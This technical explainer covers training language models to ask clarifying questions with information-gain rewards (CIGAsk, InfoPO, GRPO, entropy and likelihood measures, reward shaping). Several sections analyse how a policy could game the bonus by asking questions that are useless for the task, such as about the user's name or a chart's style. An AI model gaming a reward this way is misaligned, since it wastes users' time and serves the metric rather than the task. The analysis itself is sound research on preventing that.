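# Rewarding Language Models for Questions That Reduce Uncertainty About What the User Wants

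## What it means to reward a question

When people ask a language model for something, they often leave out a detail that the right answer depends on. The model can guess the detail or ask about it. Models trained to follow instructions often guess, and then confidently answer a question the user did not ask. One family of training methods tries to correct this by rewarding individual questions. After the user replies, a program measures how much the reply revealed about what the user wants, and the model's reward is proportional to that amount.

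These methods are a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and each update makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. They are also part of a broader change in how researchers use a model's uncertainty. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys that change. Researchers once used uncertainty to score finished answers, but newer systems use it while they work to decide whether to decline to answer, to diagnose the source of the confusion or, in the most advanced form, to decide what to ask.

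### One request with two possible answers

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example from financial question answering. A user has a table of a company's deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019 and asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" (past losses that a company can set against future taxable profit). The user wants the figure as of December 31, 2019, which is 73,260, but the request mentions no year. A model working only from a prompt asked whether the user could provide more context. The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, which was already in the request, and the model answered 131,028, a figure that wrongly combines the two years. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, was told, and answered correctly.

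The request for more context is a *generic question*. It names no missing fact, and the reply to it contained none.

A few terms make the difference between the two questions measurable. The *hidden intent* is what the user actually wants, here the 2019 figure. The training environment holds it, and the model does not see it. A *belief* is a set of probabilities over the possible intents. Someone who had read only the request might put 50% on each year. *Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is: it is zero when one intent has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them. For eight equally likely intents, and then for the four that remain after a helpful reply, the calculation is:

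- eight intents at 1/8 each: −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits
- four intents at 1/4 each: −4 × (1/4) × log₂(1/4) = 2 bits

In the tax example, the belief starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The reply about the period reduces this to zero, an *information gain* of 1 bit, while the reply to the generic question leaves it unchanged. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) An *information bonus* is a reward for a single question, based on its information gain.

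A language model does not ordinarily store a probability for each possible user intent. CIGAsk's model acts on the text of the conversation so far, and probabilities are used only when a program computes the reward. The model that supplies those probabilities is the *scorer*. Methods differ in which quantity they take from the scorer: the entropy of the belief, the number of candidates not yet ruled out, the likelihood of the true goal or correct answer, or the change in the model's next action.

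### How a conversation becomes a training signal

The model being trained is called the *policy*. At each turn in CIGAsk, it can reason privately, ask for clarification, or give a final answer, which ends the conversation. It can ask up to three times.

Human users would be far too slow as training partners. CIGAsk trains for up to 300 steps with a batch size of 32 and five attempts at each prompt, or up to 48,000 conversations if the batch size refers to prompts. Researchers therefore use a *simulated user*, a second language model that receives the hidden intent in its instructions and answers the policy's questions. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept it fixed throughout. They list as a limitation that this simulated user replies cooperatively and accurately.

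At the end of the conversation, the policy receives an *outcome reward* for completing the task correctly. In CIGAsk, this reward is a score from 0 to 1 that measures the word overlap between the final answer and the reference answer.

To turn such scores into changes in the policy, CIGAsk and many related methods use *group-relative training*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that an attempt can count as better or worse than expected. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it. It samples several attempts at the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. The *advantage* of an attempt is then

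advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and the update makes the words of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, against CIGAsk's five. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than older methods need, because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with its peers.

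### The credit problem

Basic GRPO with an outcome reward has a weakness in conversations with several turns, because it gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, whether the word belongs to the question, the reasoning or the final answer. Suppose the policy makes five attempts at the tax request, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | First move | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Information gain |
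|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which period | 73,260 | 1 | +1.22 | 1 bit |
| 2 | Asks which period | Wrong row of the table | 0 | −0.82 | 1 bit |
| 3 | Asks for more context | 73,260, by a lucky guess | 1 | +1.22 | 0 bits |
| 4 | Asks for more context | 131,028 | 0 | −0.82 | 0 bits |
| 5 | Answers at once | 131,028 | 0 | −0.82 | no question |

The update makes the right question in attempt 2 less probable because of a later mistake, and the empty question in attempt 3 more probable because of a correct guess. Across the whole group, each question has one success and one failure, so the update favors neither overall. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls attempts like the second "honorable failures" because the policy elicited the right information but failed at the execution and received no reward.

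This is mostly a problem of noise. If asking for the year makes success more likely, then over enough groups that question will receive more positive advantages than the empty one, and training will come to favour it. But this may take many conversations, and each one needs a simulated user. The problem is harder when the policy cannot yet use the reply. If it misreads the table whichever year the user gives, it succeeds no more often after a good question than after a bad one, and the outcome reward fails to separate the two questions even on average.

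The policy also learns nothing from a group whose attempts all have the same outcome. If all five attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, even if two of the attempts asked for the year and three did not. The same is true if all five succeed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a refinement of GRPO, discards such groups and samples further prompts until the batch is full. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that this filter removed 60.7% of groups in a run on mathematics with tools. Filtering keeps the remaining updates useful, but it also discards whatever the policy could have learned about asking from the failed conversations.

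A reward for each question is meant to help with both difficulties. In the table, attempts 1 and 2 would earn the bonus for their question and attempts 3 and 4 would not, whatever happened afterwards. A group in which every attempt failed would still contain good and bad questions to compare. Kong and colleagues use this by giving the bonus more weight when the outcomes within a group hardly differ.

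Rewards for intermediate steps were already familiar from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO that scores every step of a solution and credits each word with the scores from that point on. These scores are hard to obtain because models that grade steps typically need training data with a label for each step. Clarifying questions are easier to score because the training environment already contains the hidden intent or the correct answer. A scorer can compare the probability it assigns to that intent or answer with and without the user's reply, so nobody has to label the question.

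However, the bonus gives no signal when the policy doesn't ask a question, so Li and colleagues add a separate reward that depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the policy asked a question. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that no bonus of this kind can recover the missing signal if every sampled attempt is degenerate or every reply is uninformative. A deeper concern is that the bonus rewards learning about the user, which is only a means to completing the task, so a policy might earn it by asking questions that are unnecessary for the task.

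### Older work on choosing what to ask

Statisticians drew the same distinction between learning and acting in studying the design of experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much a scientist learns from an experiment about an unknown quantity, given the probabilities the scientist assigned beforehand. A clarifying question fits this scheme closely, with the question as the experiment, the reply as its result, and the user's hidden intent as the unknown quantity. But Lindley applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision, and an assistant that must report one tax figure has to decide which figure to give.

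The two aims can coincide. Bernardo showed in 1979 that choosing the experiment with the most expected information is a special case of choosing the one with the highest expected utility, provided the scientist's decision is described suitably and the utility function meets a reasonable constraint. Part of the motive was that scientists rarely have a clear idea of what their results will be worth. The designers of a training environment score the final answer themselves, so they have to justify rewarding information by the credit problem instead.

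David MacKay brought expected information into machine learning as a way for a program to choose which data to collect next. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), he derived three criteria, one for each of three specifications of what one wants information about, and warned that all three assume a correct set of hypotheses. The same assumption can fail in a conversation. If a scorer considers only "2018" and "2019" but the user wanted the change between the two years, a reply could reduce the entropy to zero even though the true intent was never among the options. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), Bickford Smith and colleagues objected that information about a model's parameters can have little relevance to the predictions one needs, so they measured the information gained about the predictions instead.

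Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the decision-maker's standard to clarifying questions. In their example, someone posts a request for help with configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu the person has is a good question. Asking for the make of their wifi card is a poor one, because the answer is unlikely to help, even though it would tell the helper something new about the computer. Asking whether they run one exact combination of version, kernel and processor type is too specific, since a "no" leaves nearly everything open. Rao and Daumé scored a question by its *expected value of perfect information*:

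value of a question = sum over possible answers of (probability of the answer) × (usefulness of the post with that answer added)

They trained neural networks to estimate both factors from 77,097 triples of post, question and answer on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the estimates to rank ten candidate questions for each post. As a proxy for usefulness, they trained a network to distinguish a post's own question and answer from nine other pairs taken from similar posts. This training signal did not include whether the answer led to a solution.

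Rao and Daumé's data also suggest that good questions are hard to define. When two experts each chose the best candidate question for a post, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is full agreement), although each usually found the other's choice acceptable. About 7% of the questions Rao and Daumé first collected were suggestions, such as "have you considered installing X?". These human-written questions resemble *leading questions*, which suggest their own answer and invite agreement.

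The idea of adding information gain to a reward comes from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) studied agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will react. An earlier design rewarded the agent whenever its predictions failed. In a partly random world, that reward draws the agent towards whatever is inherently unpredictable, where its predictions keep failing and never improve. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent when its predictions became more reliable. In a test world of 100 states, prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. A clarifying question can fail as the earlier design did if the reply is surprising but reveals nothing about the request.

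Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used the form that a simple information bonus still takes:

total reward = external reward + η × information gain

The gain is the change in the agent's belief about how its environment works, and the weight η sets how strongly the agent explores. The tests used simulated control tasks with very rare rewards, such as one where a car earns a point only when it escapes a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, so they had as little to learn from as a group of attempts that all fail. The bonus improved performance significantly.

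The agent of Houthooft and colleagues learns about a single environment. Once it knows that environment well, the amount it learns hardly varies between actions, so the external reward determines what it does. By contrast, a policy that asks users clarifying questions meets a new hidden intent in every conversation. Its uncertainty about the user starts afresh each time, so the bonus does not fade with experience and remains part of what training optimises unless the designers reduce its weight.

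## How the information in an answer is measured

Researchers measure the information in a reply in four main ways, which can give different results. To compare them, suppose the company's table in the tax example lists federal and state loss carryforwards separately for both 2018 and 2019. The request for the "operating loss carryforward amount" now has four equally likely meanings, and the user wants the federal figure for 2019. The policy might ask "Which year do you mean?", and the reply "2019" would leave two possible meanings. Or it might ask for more context, and the user would restate the request.

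### The drop in entropy

If a belief gives each intent z the probability p(z), its entropy and the information gain of a reply are:

H = − sum over z of p(z) × log₂ p(z)

gain = H before the reply − H after the reply

The belief in the example starts with 2 bits of entropy. The reply "2019" leaves two intents with probability 1/2 each, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the information gain is 1 bit. The restatement leaves the entropy at 2 bits, so its gain is zero.

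The hard part is getting a belief to measure. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, trained a model called Nous to question users about a scientific diagram before describing it in full. They represent a diagram as a list of attributes, such as its layout, its colours and its number of components. The starting probability of each value is its frequency in a collection of published figures. They also assume that the attributes are independent of each other given the conversation, so the total entropy is simply the sum over attributes. A reply that settles an attribute brings its entropy to zero, and the reward becomes

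reward = sum of the earlier entropies of the attributes that the reply settles

This reward is never negative, because replies only make attributes certain. It is largest for attributes that vary widely across published figures, regardless of how much a particular user cares about them. Sun and colleagues chose this to avoid setting weights by hand. But the reward assumes that attributes are independent. If certain layouts usually go with certain numbers of components, an answer about one also gives information about the other, and the sum counts the shared information twice.

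Many requests do not break down into a list of attributes. *CLAIM* (2026) handles these by having several language models answer the request, grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. It then repeats the procedure with the clarifying question and a simulated reply added. In the tax example, the answers might fall into four groups before the reply and two after it. This procedure measures how much the models agree, so a mistake they all share would count as certainty.

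### The narrowing of a candidate list

A simpler measure counts the intents that are still possible:

gain = log₂(number of candidates before) − log₂(number after)

When the possible intents are equally likely, the information in an answer equals the drop in entropy. The reply "2019" narrows the list from four intents to two, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. The restatement adds no information.

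Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, use this measure to train a system that outlines objects in images and videos. A user might ask for "the red car" without noticing that the video contains two. One term of the reward is the total reduction in entropy over the conversation divided by the starting entropy, so it runs from 0 to 1, and the tax question would score 0.5. The system cannot observe how many candidates remain, so a judge model estimates the count after every turn, using the video, descriptions of all the candidates and the finished dialogue. The second term is the share of questions that shortened the list, so each wasted question lowers the reward.

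With exact counts, the gains from successive questions add up, and the total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end of the conversation. Asking for the year and then asking "Federal or state?" yields 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the same as one question that settles both. Asking for the year again adds nothing. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes this additive measure as an ideal case, which it then approximates with numerical representations of text.

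However, counting ignores probabilities, so ruling out a very unlikely intent can receive the same reward as ruling out a likely one. Neither counting nor entropy depends on which intent is the true one. If a scorer misread the reply as "2018", the list would still shrink from four to two and the entropy would still fall by 1 bit. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which concerns models that look up evidence, also objects that an entropy reward can be positive when the model becomes confidently wrong. Its training reward uses the probability of the correct answer instead.

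### The likelihood gain

The *likelihood gain* is the rise in the log-probability of the true intent, z*. If q is the probability that the scorer assigns,

gain = log q(z* given context, question and reply) − log q(z* given context)

The reply "2019" raises the probability of the true intent from 1/4 to 1/2, again a gain of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. The restatement produces no gain. If the scorer misread the reply as "2018", the probability of the true intent would fall and the gain would be negative.

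*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to an agent that handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. The true intent is a passage of text, which might give a customer's name and postcode, the shoes to exchange and the gift card to use. The program computes the probability of this text by *teacher forcing*. It feeds the true text to the scorer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than letting the scorer write its own guess at the goal, and records the probability the scorer gave to each token, given the correct tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

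A long goal has more tokens to contribute to this sum than a short one. Deng and colleagues therefore use *length normalisation*, dividing the sum by the number of tokens in the goal, L:

reward = (1/L) × sum over the goal's tokens of [log q(token given context, question, reply and earlier tokens) − log q(token given context and earlier tokens)]

If the goal in the tax example were 10 tokens long, its gain of 0.69 nats would become 0.069 nats per token. Dividing by length makes almost no difference within a group of attempts that share a goal, because group-relative training rescales the rewards. It would matter if a program added the gain to another reward or cut it off at a fixed limit. When the policy asks nothing, the two terms are identical, so the reward is zero.

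In Deng and colleagues' example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. A question about how the customer wanted to pay led them to give a gift card number. This raised the average log-probability of the goal from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of +0.65. The probability of a typical token in the goal rose from about 3.8% to 7.3%. A question that only asked the customer to confirm the exchange led them to restate what they had already said, and its reward was −0.05.

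Some of the gain from the reply with the card number may come from repetition, because that reply also described both pairs of sneakers in full, in words close to those of the goal. Deng and colleagues attribute the small loss for the restatement to a length penalty, but L is the length of the goal, which is the same in both terms. The loss more likely comes from a shift in the scorer's predictions when the conversation gets longer, even if the added text contains nothing new.

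Bayes' rule gives another way to read the measure:

gain = log [probability of this reply from a user with the true goal / probability of this reply from any user]

Someone who wants the federal figure for 2019 will certainly reply "2019", and half of all users would give that reply, so it scores log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. A reply that every user would give scores zero. This interpretation assumes that all the probabilities come from one consistent distribution. A language model's probabilities may not be consistent in this way when they come from two different prompts, one with the exchange and one without.

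Li and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model to score the correct answer instead of a description of the goal. They also remove less from the comparison, since both terms include the policy's question and one omits only the user's reply. This matters for leading questions, whose wording can itself shift the score. They limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, which stops a single extreme score from dominating but allows larger gains than losses. If irrelevant replies raised the log-probability by 1.5 nats half the time and lowered it by 1.5 nats the other half, the average gain would be zero before the limits and +0.5 nats after them.

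The measure also works for questions to sources other than the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains one model to ask the user questions and to check facts with a verifier. The reward is how much the answer raises the likelihood of the user's goal, if the question went to the user, or of the correct next action, if it went to the verifier.

### The change in the next action

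InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, needs neither a list of intents nor the true one. It looks at what the policy did after the reply and computes how much less probable that action would have been without it. The program replaces the reply with a placeholder, the text "No information found.", and scores the same tokens again by teacher forcing:

reward = (1/L) × sum over the next action's tokens of [log π(token given history, reply and earlier tokens) − log π(token given history, placeholder and earlier tokens)]

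Here π is the policy's own probability and L is the number of tokens in the next action. Suppose the user replies "2019" and the policy immediately gives the federal figure for 2019. If that action has probability 1/2 after the reply and 1/4 after the placeholder, the gain is 1 bit before dividing by L. A more careful policy might instead ask "Federal or state?". If it would have asked that whatever the user said about the year, the gain is zero, even though the reply ruled out half of the possible intents.

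| Measure | "Which year?", answered "2019" | Request for context, answered with a restatement | What the program must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 0 | A probability for every intent |
| Narrowing of the list | log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 0 | How many intents remain |
| Likelihood gain | log₂ 1/2 − log₂ 1/4 = 1 bit | 0 | The true intent or correct answer |
| Change in next action | 1 bit if the policy answers at once, 0 if its next move would have been the same | 0 if the policy treats the restatement like the placeholder | The policy's own probabilities |

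The values in the table leave out length normalisation and assume a scorer that reads every reply correctly.

### How a good question can lose reward

The measures agree so well in this example partly because the starting belief was even. In the version with only two possible figures, the scorer might instead start out 90% sure that the user means 2018, when the user actually wants 2019. The policy asks "Is this for the current audit?", the user says yes, and the scorer's belief moves to 50% for each year.

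The scorer has gone from confidently wrong to undecided, which is progress, but its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The entropy reward is therefore −0.53 bits, while the likelihood gain is log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = +2.32 bits. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026) offers some evidence that being undecided is better than being confidently wrong. In one of its simulations, sharp beliefs attached to the wrong drivers gave worse results than treating all the possibilities as equally likely.

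Statisticians have long known that a single observation can increase uncertainty. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) contrasts Lindley's measure, the difference in entropy, with one based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = sum over z of p(z) × log [p(z) / q(z)]

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With p as the new belief and q as the old one, it measures how far the belief moved, which is 0.74 bits for the audit question. Using it as a reward never penalizes a question, but it also rewards movement in the wrong direction. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) argues that an observation's value should be calculated using the best-informed belief available and recalculated whenever further evidence arrives. Once the true intent is known for certain, that value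 equals the likelihood gain.

The difference in entropy and the divergence have the same average over all possible replies, and this average is never negative. To see how this works for the audit question, suppose that users who want 2019 always say yes, while users who want 2018 say yes one time in nine. According to the scorer's belief, "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.8. A "no" rules out 2019 and removes all 0.47 bits of entropy, so

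average gain = 0.2 × (−0.53) + 0.8 × 0.47 = +0.27 bits

However, these weights come from the scorer's own belief, which is wrong here. If half of all users actually want 2019, the probability of "yes" is 5/9 and the average entropy reward is −0.09 bits. A policy trained on this reward would learn to avoid the question, even though the reply carries 0.74 bits of true information about what the user wants. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem only because their replies settle attributes outright, so the model never becomes less certain.

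### What an imperfect scorer measures

The likelihood gain does not have this particular fault, but its average also depends on the scorer's errors. Let p be the true probabilities, meaning how often users who make this request want each intent, and how often they do so after giving a particular reply y. Let q be the scorer's probabilities. The gain for one conversation can be split by adding and subtracting the logarithms of the true probabilities:

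log q(z|y) − log q(z) = log [p(z|y) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / q(z)] − log [p(z|y) / q(z|y)]

Averaging each part over users and their replies gives

average likelihood gain = I(z; y) + KL(p(z)‖q(z)) − average over y of KL(p(z|y)‖q(z|y))

The term I(z; y) is the *mutual information*, the average amount that the reply actually reveals about the intent. The other two terms are the scorer's error before the reply (the prior error) and its average error afterward (the posterior error).

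When the scorer starts with the right probabilities, the prior error is zero and the average gain cannot exceed the true information. This special case is the Barber–Agakov bound, a standard tool for estimating mutual information. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) shows that the shortfall equals the average posterior error. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proves that the shortfall disappears only if the scorer's probabilities after the observation are correct. A language model used as a scorer is not guaranteed to start with the right probabilities, so its average gain can be too high or too low.

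The audit question shows both errors at once. Half of all users want each year, but the scorer starts at 90% for 2018. Its prior error is 0.737 bits. After a "yes" it believes 50/50, when in truth 90% of the users who say yes want 2019. After a "no" it is right. The posterior error therefore averages 0.295 bits, and

average likelihood gain = 0.739 + 0.737 − 0.295 = 1.181 bits

This is well above the 0.739 bits of information in the reply. The excess comes from the scorer correcting its own inaccurate starting probabilities. A reply with no information could score above zero in the same way. If the longer conversation merely made the scorer less confident, shifting its probabilities from 90/10 to 50/50, the average gain would be 0.737 bits.

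The posterior error has the opposite effect. The policy gets too little credit when the scorer fails to use information in the reply. Suppose the scorer correctly starts at 50/50 between two years, and the user names the right one in a phrase that only moves the scorer to 70% for that year. The reply carries 1 bit, but the policy receives credit for 0.49. The small loss for the restatement in the sneaker example looks like the same kind of error.

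Information that a model cannot use is worth little to it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information as the improvement in prediction that a given family of models can achieve with an observation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which increases the information that a reader can use. Li and colleagues relate their reward to this theory, but the theory takes the best model in the family for each case, including one that ignores the observation if it is unhelpful, so usable information is never negative on average. A single frozen scorer cannot be swapped for a model that ignores irrelevant text, so such text can make its predictions worse.

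How much the two errors distort training depends on what the program compares. In the method of Deng and colleagues, all the questions in a group start from the same context, so they share the same prior error, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The posterior error differs between questions, so training favours questions whose replies are easy for the scorer to interpret. The prior error still affects the choice between asking and staying silent, because silence always earns zero. In the method of Li and colleagues, the baseline contains the question itself, so the prior error can also vary between questions.

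A scorer's errors can also build up over several turns. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* proves that a belief still converges on the truth, though more slowly, if the scorer's error per turn is small compared with how sharply the replies separate the possibilities. If the scorer swaps two possibilities, the belief converges on the wrong one just as quickly. Entropy falls in both cases, so only a measure that uses the true intent can distinguish them.

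### InfoPO's two theorems

Kong and colleagues support their reward with two theorems. The first is that the average reward for a turn equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the policy's next action, given the conversation so far. This average is therefore high when different replies lead the policy to take different actions.

The proof compares the policy's action after the actual reply with an *averaged policy*, which is what the policy would do on average over all the replies the user might have given. The training program instead compares it with what the policy would do after the placeholder text. By the algebra in the previous section, the average reward before division by length then equals the mutual information plus the divergence between the averaged policy and the policy's behaviour after the placeholder.

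That extra term is never negative, and it can reward a question whose answer reveals nothing. Suppose the policy asks for more context, every user restates the request, and the policy then always guesses a figure. If "No information found." replaced the user's reply, the policy would guess only one time in ten, with the same preferences among the figures, and would otherwise ask again. Each guess earns log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.3 bits, although the replies revealed nothing. Kong and colleagues tested four placeholders, including random tokens, and found average scores between 0.193 and 0.220, with no statistically significant differences. This suggests that the exact wording matters little, but the test did not compare the placeholders with the averaged policy. The proof also leaves out the division by the length of the next action, and that division breaks the equality whenever actions differ in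 length.

The second theorem concerns success at the task. If there are M equally likely intents and the policy identifies the right one with probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem requires that

average total reward ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ × log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For the four tax figures, a 90% success rate would require at least 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. Blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and for that rate the requirement is zero.

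The reasoning starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can guess correctly with a given amount of information. A policy that usually succeeds must act in a way that depends on the user's intent, and it can learn about the intent only from replies. These steps are sound, but the proof then drops a term for the influence of earlier replies on later actions, and without this term the bound can fail. For example, a policy might always ask for the year, then always ask "Federal or state?", and then give the right figure. The reply about the year does not change the next action, so it gets no reward. The reply "federal" gets 1 bit. The policy succeeds every time with a total of 1 bit, although the theorem requires 2. Restoring the term repairs the bound, but the bound then applies to a larger quantity than the reward InfoPO computes.

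Even a correct version would show only that success requires some information, not that more reward leads to more success, because the first theorem concerns information about the reply rather than the intent. A policy could ask for the user's name and begin its next message with it. With a thousand equally common names, the reply and the next action would share about 10 bits, ten times as much as with an immediately useful answer about the year, but the name would not help the policy choose which figure to give.

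Kong and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in customer-service conversations. The average score was 0.380 after actions they classed as good and 0.017 after meaningless ones. But they classed as good any message that was neither empty nor repeated, so a question about the user's name would have counted.

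## When a bonus for information changes the best behaviour

A question about the user's name can earn a large information bonus without helping the policy choose the right figure. The outcome reward alone does not favour asking it, but adding the bonus during training may make the question worthwhile, depending on how the designers construct and weight the bonus.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

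*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards its goal, but it can backfire. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that early designs rewarded learners for reaching a promising area without penalising them for leaving it, so a learner could collect the reward repeatedly by leaving and returning.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. It assigns every state a number called its *potential*, and each step earns

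shaping reward = potential after the step − potential before the step

A learner that leaves an area and comes back gains nothing, because the rewards and penalties cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward preserves the best policy. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy the best one, unless one assumes more about the environment. (If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the formula shrinks the potential after the step by the same factor.)

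In a clarifying conversation, the state includes what the policy has learned about the user. In 2013, Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, defined potentials over beliefs, including one that measures how certain a belief is. Negative entropy is a potential of this kind, and the shaping reward for a question then equals the information gain:

(−H after the reply) − (−H before the reply) = H before − H after

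Over a conversation with N questions, the intermediate entropies cancel, so the gains add up to H₀ − H_N. The same cancellation happens when a program counts candidates.

The starting entropy H₀ depends only on the request, so it cannot influence what the policy learns to do, but the final entropy H_N depends on the policy's questions. The policy therefore earns extra reward for ending the conversation certain about what the user wants, whether or not that helps with the task, unless something offsets this reward.

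Grześ showed that this leftover term can change the best policy whenever a task can end in more than one state. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner prefers the state with no reward. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the attempt ends. With negative entropy as the potential, giving the final answer then adds a last bonus of H_N, the uncertainty that remains. Every conversation about the request receives the same total bonus, H₀, so the bonus cannot favour one policy over another. The same correction works for the likelihood gain, with the log-probability of the true intent as the potential.

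### The wrong question can win

Suppose a user asks for a chart, and the policy may ask one question before drawing it. The user has one of eight equally likely visual styles in mind, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and wants the data for either 2018 or 2019, which is 1 bit. The outcome reward is 1 if the chart shows the right year and 0 otherwise, and style does not affect it. With a bonus of w per bit, the policy's average rewards are:

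| Behaviour | Chance of success | Information gain | Outcome plus bonus | With the final payment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the chart at once | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 + 4w |
| Asks about style | 0.5 | 3 bits | 0.5 + 3w | 0.5 + 4w |
| Asks about the year | 1 | 1 bit | 1 + w | 1 + 4w |

Without the final bonus, asking about style is best when 0.5 + 3w > 1 + w, or w > 0.25. A policy trained with a larger weight would learn to ask about style and guess the year, and it would be right half the time. With the final bonus, asking about the year is best at every weight.

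The amount of information in a reply is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead start from the *value of information*, the principle behind Rao and Daumé's score for clarifying questions:

value of a question = average over replies of (best expected outcome after the reply) − best expected outcome now

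The question about the year is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the question about style is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A question's value depends on what the user is trying to do. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

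A reply can be useless even when it concerns the detail that decides the outcome. Suppose the policy assigns a 75% probability to the user wanting 2019, and the reply to its question will change that to either 90% or 60%, with equal probability. The policy will choose 2019 in both cases, so the reply cannot change its chance of success. But entropy falls from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.72, so the policy earns a bonus.

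The bonus also depends on what the scorer tries to predict. Deng and colleagues score a description of the user's whole goal, so a detail can earn a bonus just because the description mentions it. Li and colleagues score only the correct answer, so learning the user's preferred style would earn nothing if the answer were the same in every style. Scoring only the answer removes the most obvious waste, but information can still earn a bonus without being useful. In the 75% case, the reply still makes the scorer better at predicting the correct year on average.

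A question can also be valuable for what it makes possible later. Someone helping with a software fault might ask which operating system the user has. The answer may not point to a particular repair, but it tells the helper which log file to ask for next. M R and colleagues cite this kind of dependence between questions as a reason to treat clarification as a sequence of decisions. An outcome reward at the end of the conversation includes this later value, but the formula above omits it when applied to one question at a time.

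### What the guarantee costs

The final bonus term leaves the best policy unchanged, but in group-relative training it can also remove the benefit of having a bonus. In the earlier example, five attempts at the tax request failed, and two of them asked for the year. Each attempt receives an outcome reward of zero and a total bonus of w × H₀. Because the five totals are equal, all the advantages are zero, as they were without a bonus.

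Giving each turn its own credit does not help if that credit is the sum of all later rewards. An informative question gets a larger immediate bonus, but it leaves less uncertainty, which reduces the final bonus by the same amount. The total bonus is therefore the same whatever the policy asks.

A learner that does not wait for the end of the conversation can still benefit from the bonus. PPO, for example, can credit a question with its immediate reward plus a second network's prediction of the rewards to come. Early in training, that network does not yet predict the smaller final reward that follows an informative question, so the question gets extra credit. This extra credit disappears as the predictions improve. Eck and colleagues found a similar benefit in planning. Their agent moves around a grid, inspects rocks of unknown quality, collects the good ones and earns 10 points for leaving.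 When it could look only a few steps ahead, it tended to leave for the certain 10 points. Adding a potential that encouraged it to become certain about the rocks first greatly increased its score.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert curiosity bonuses into potential-based form. In two small simulated worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training.

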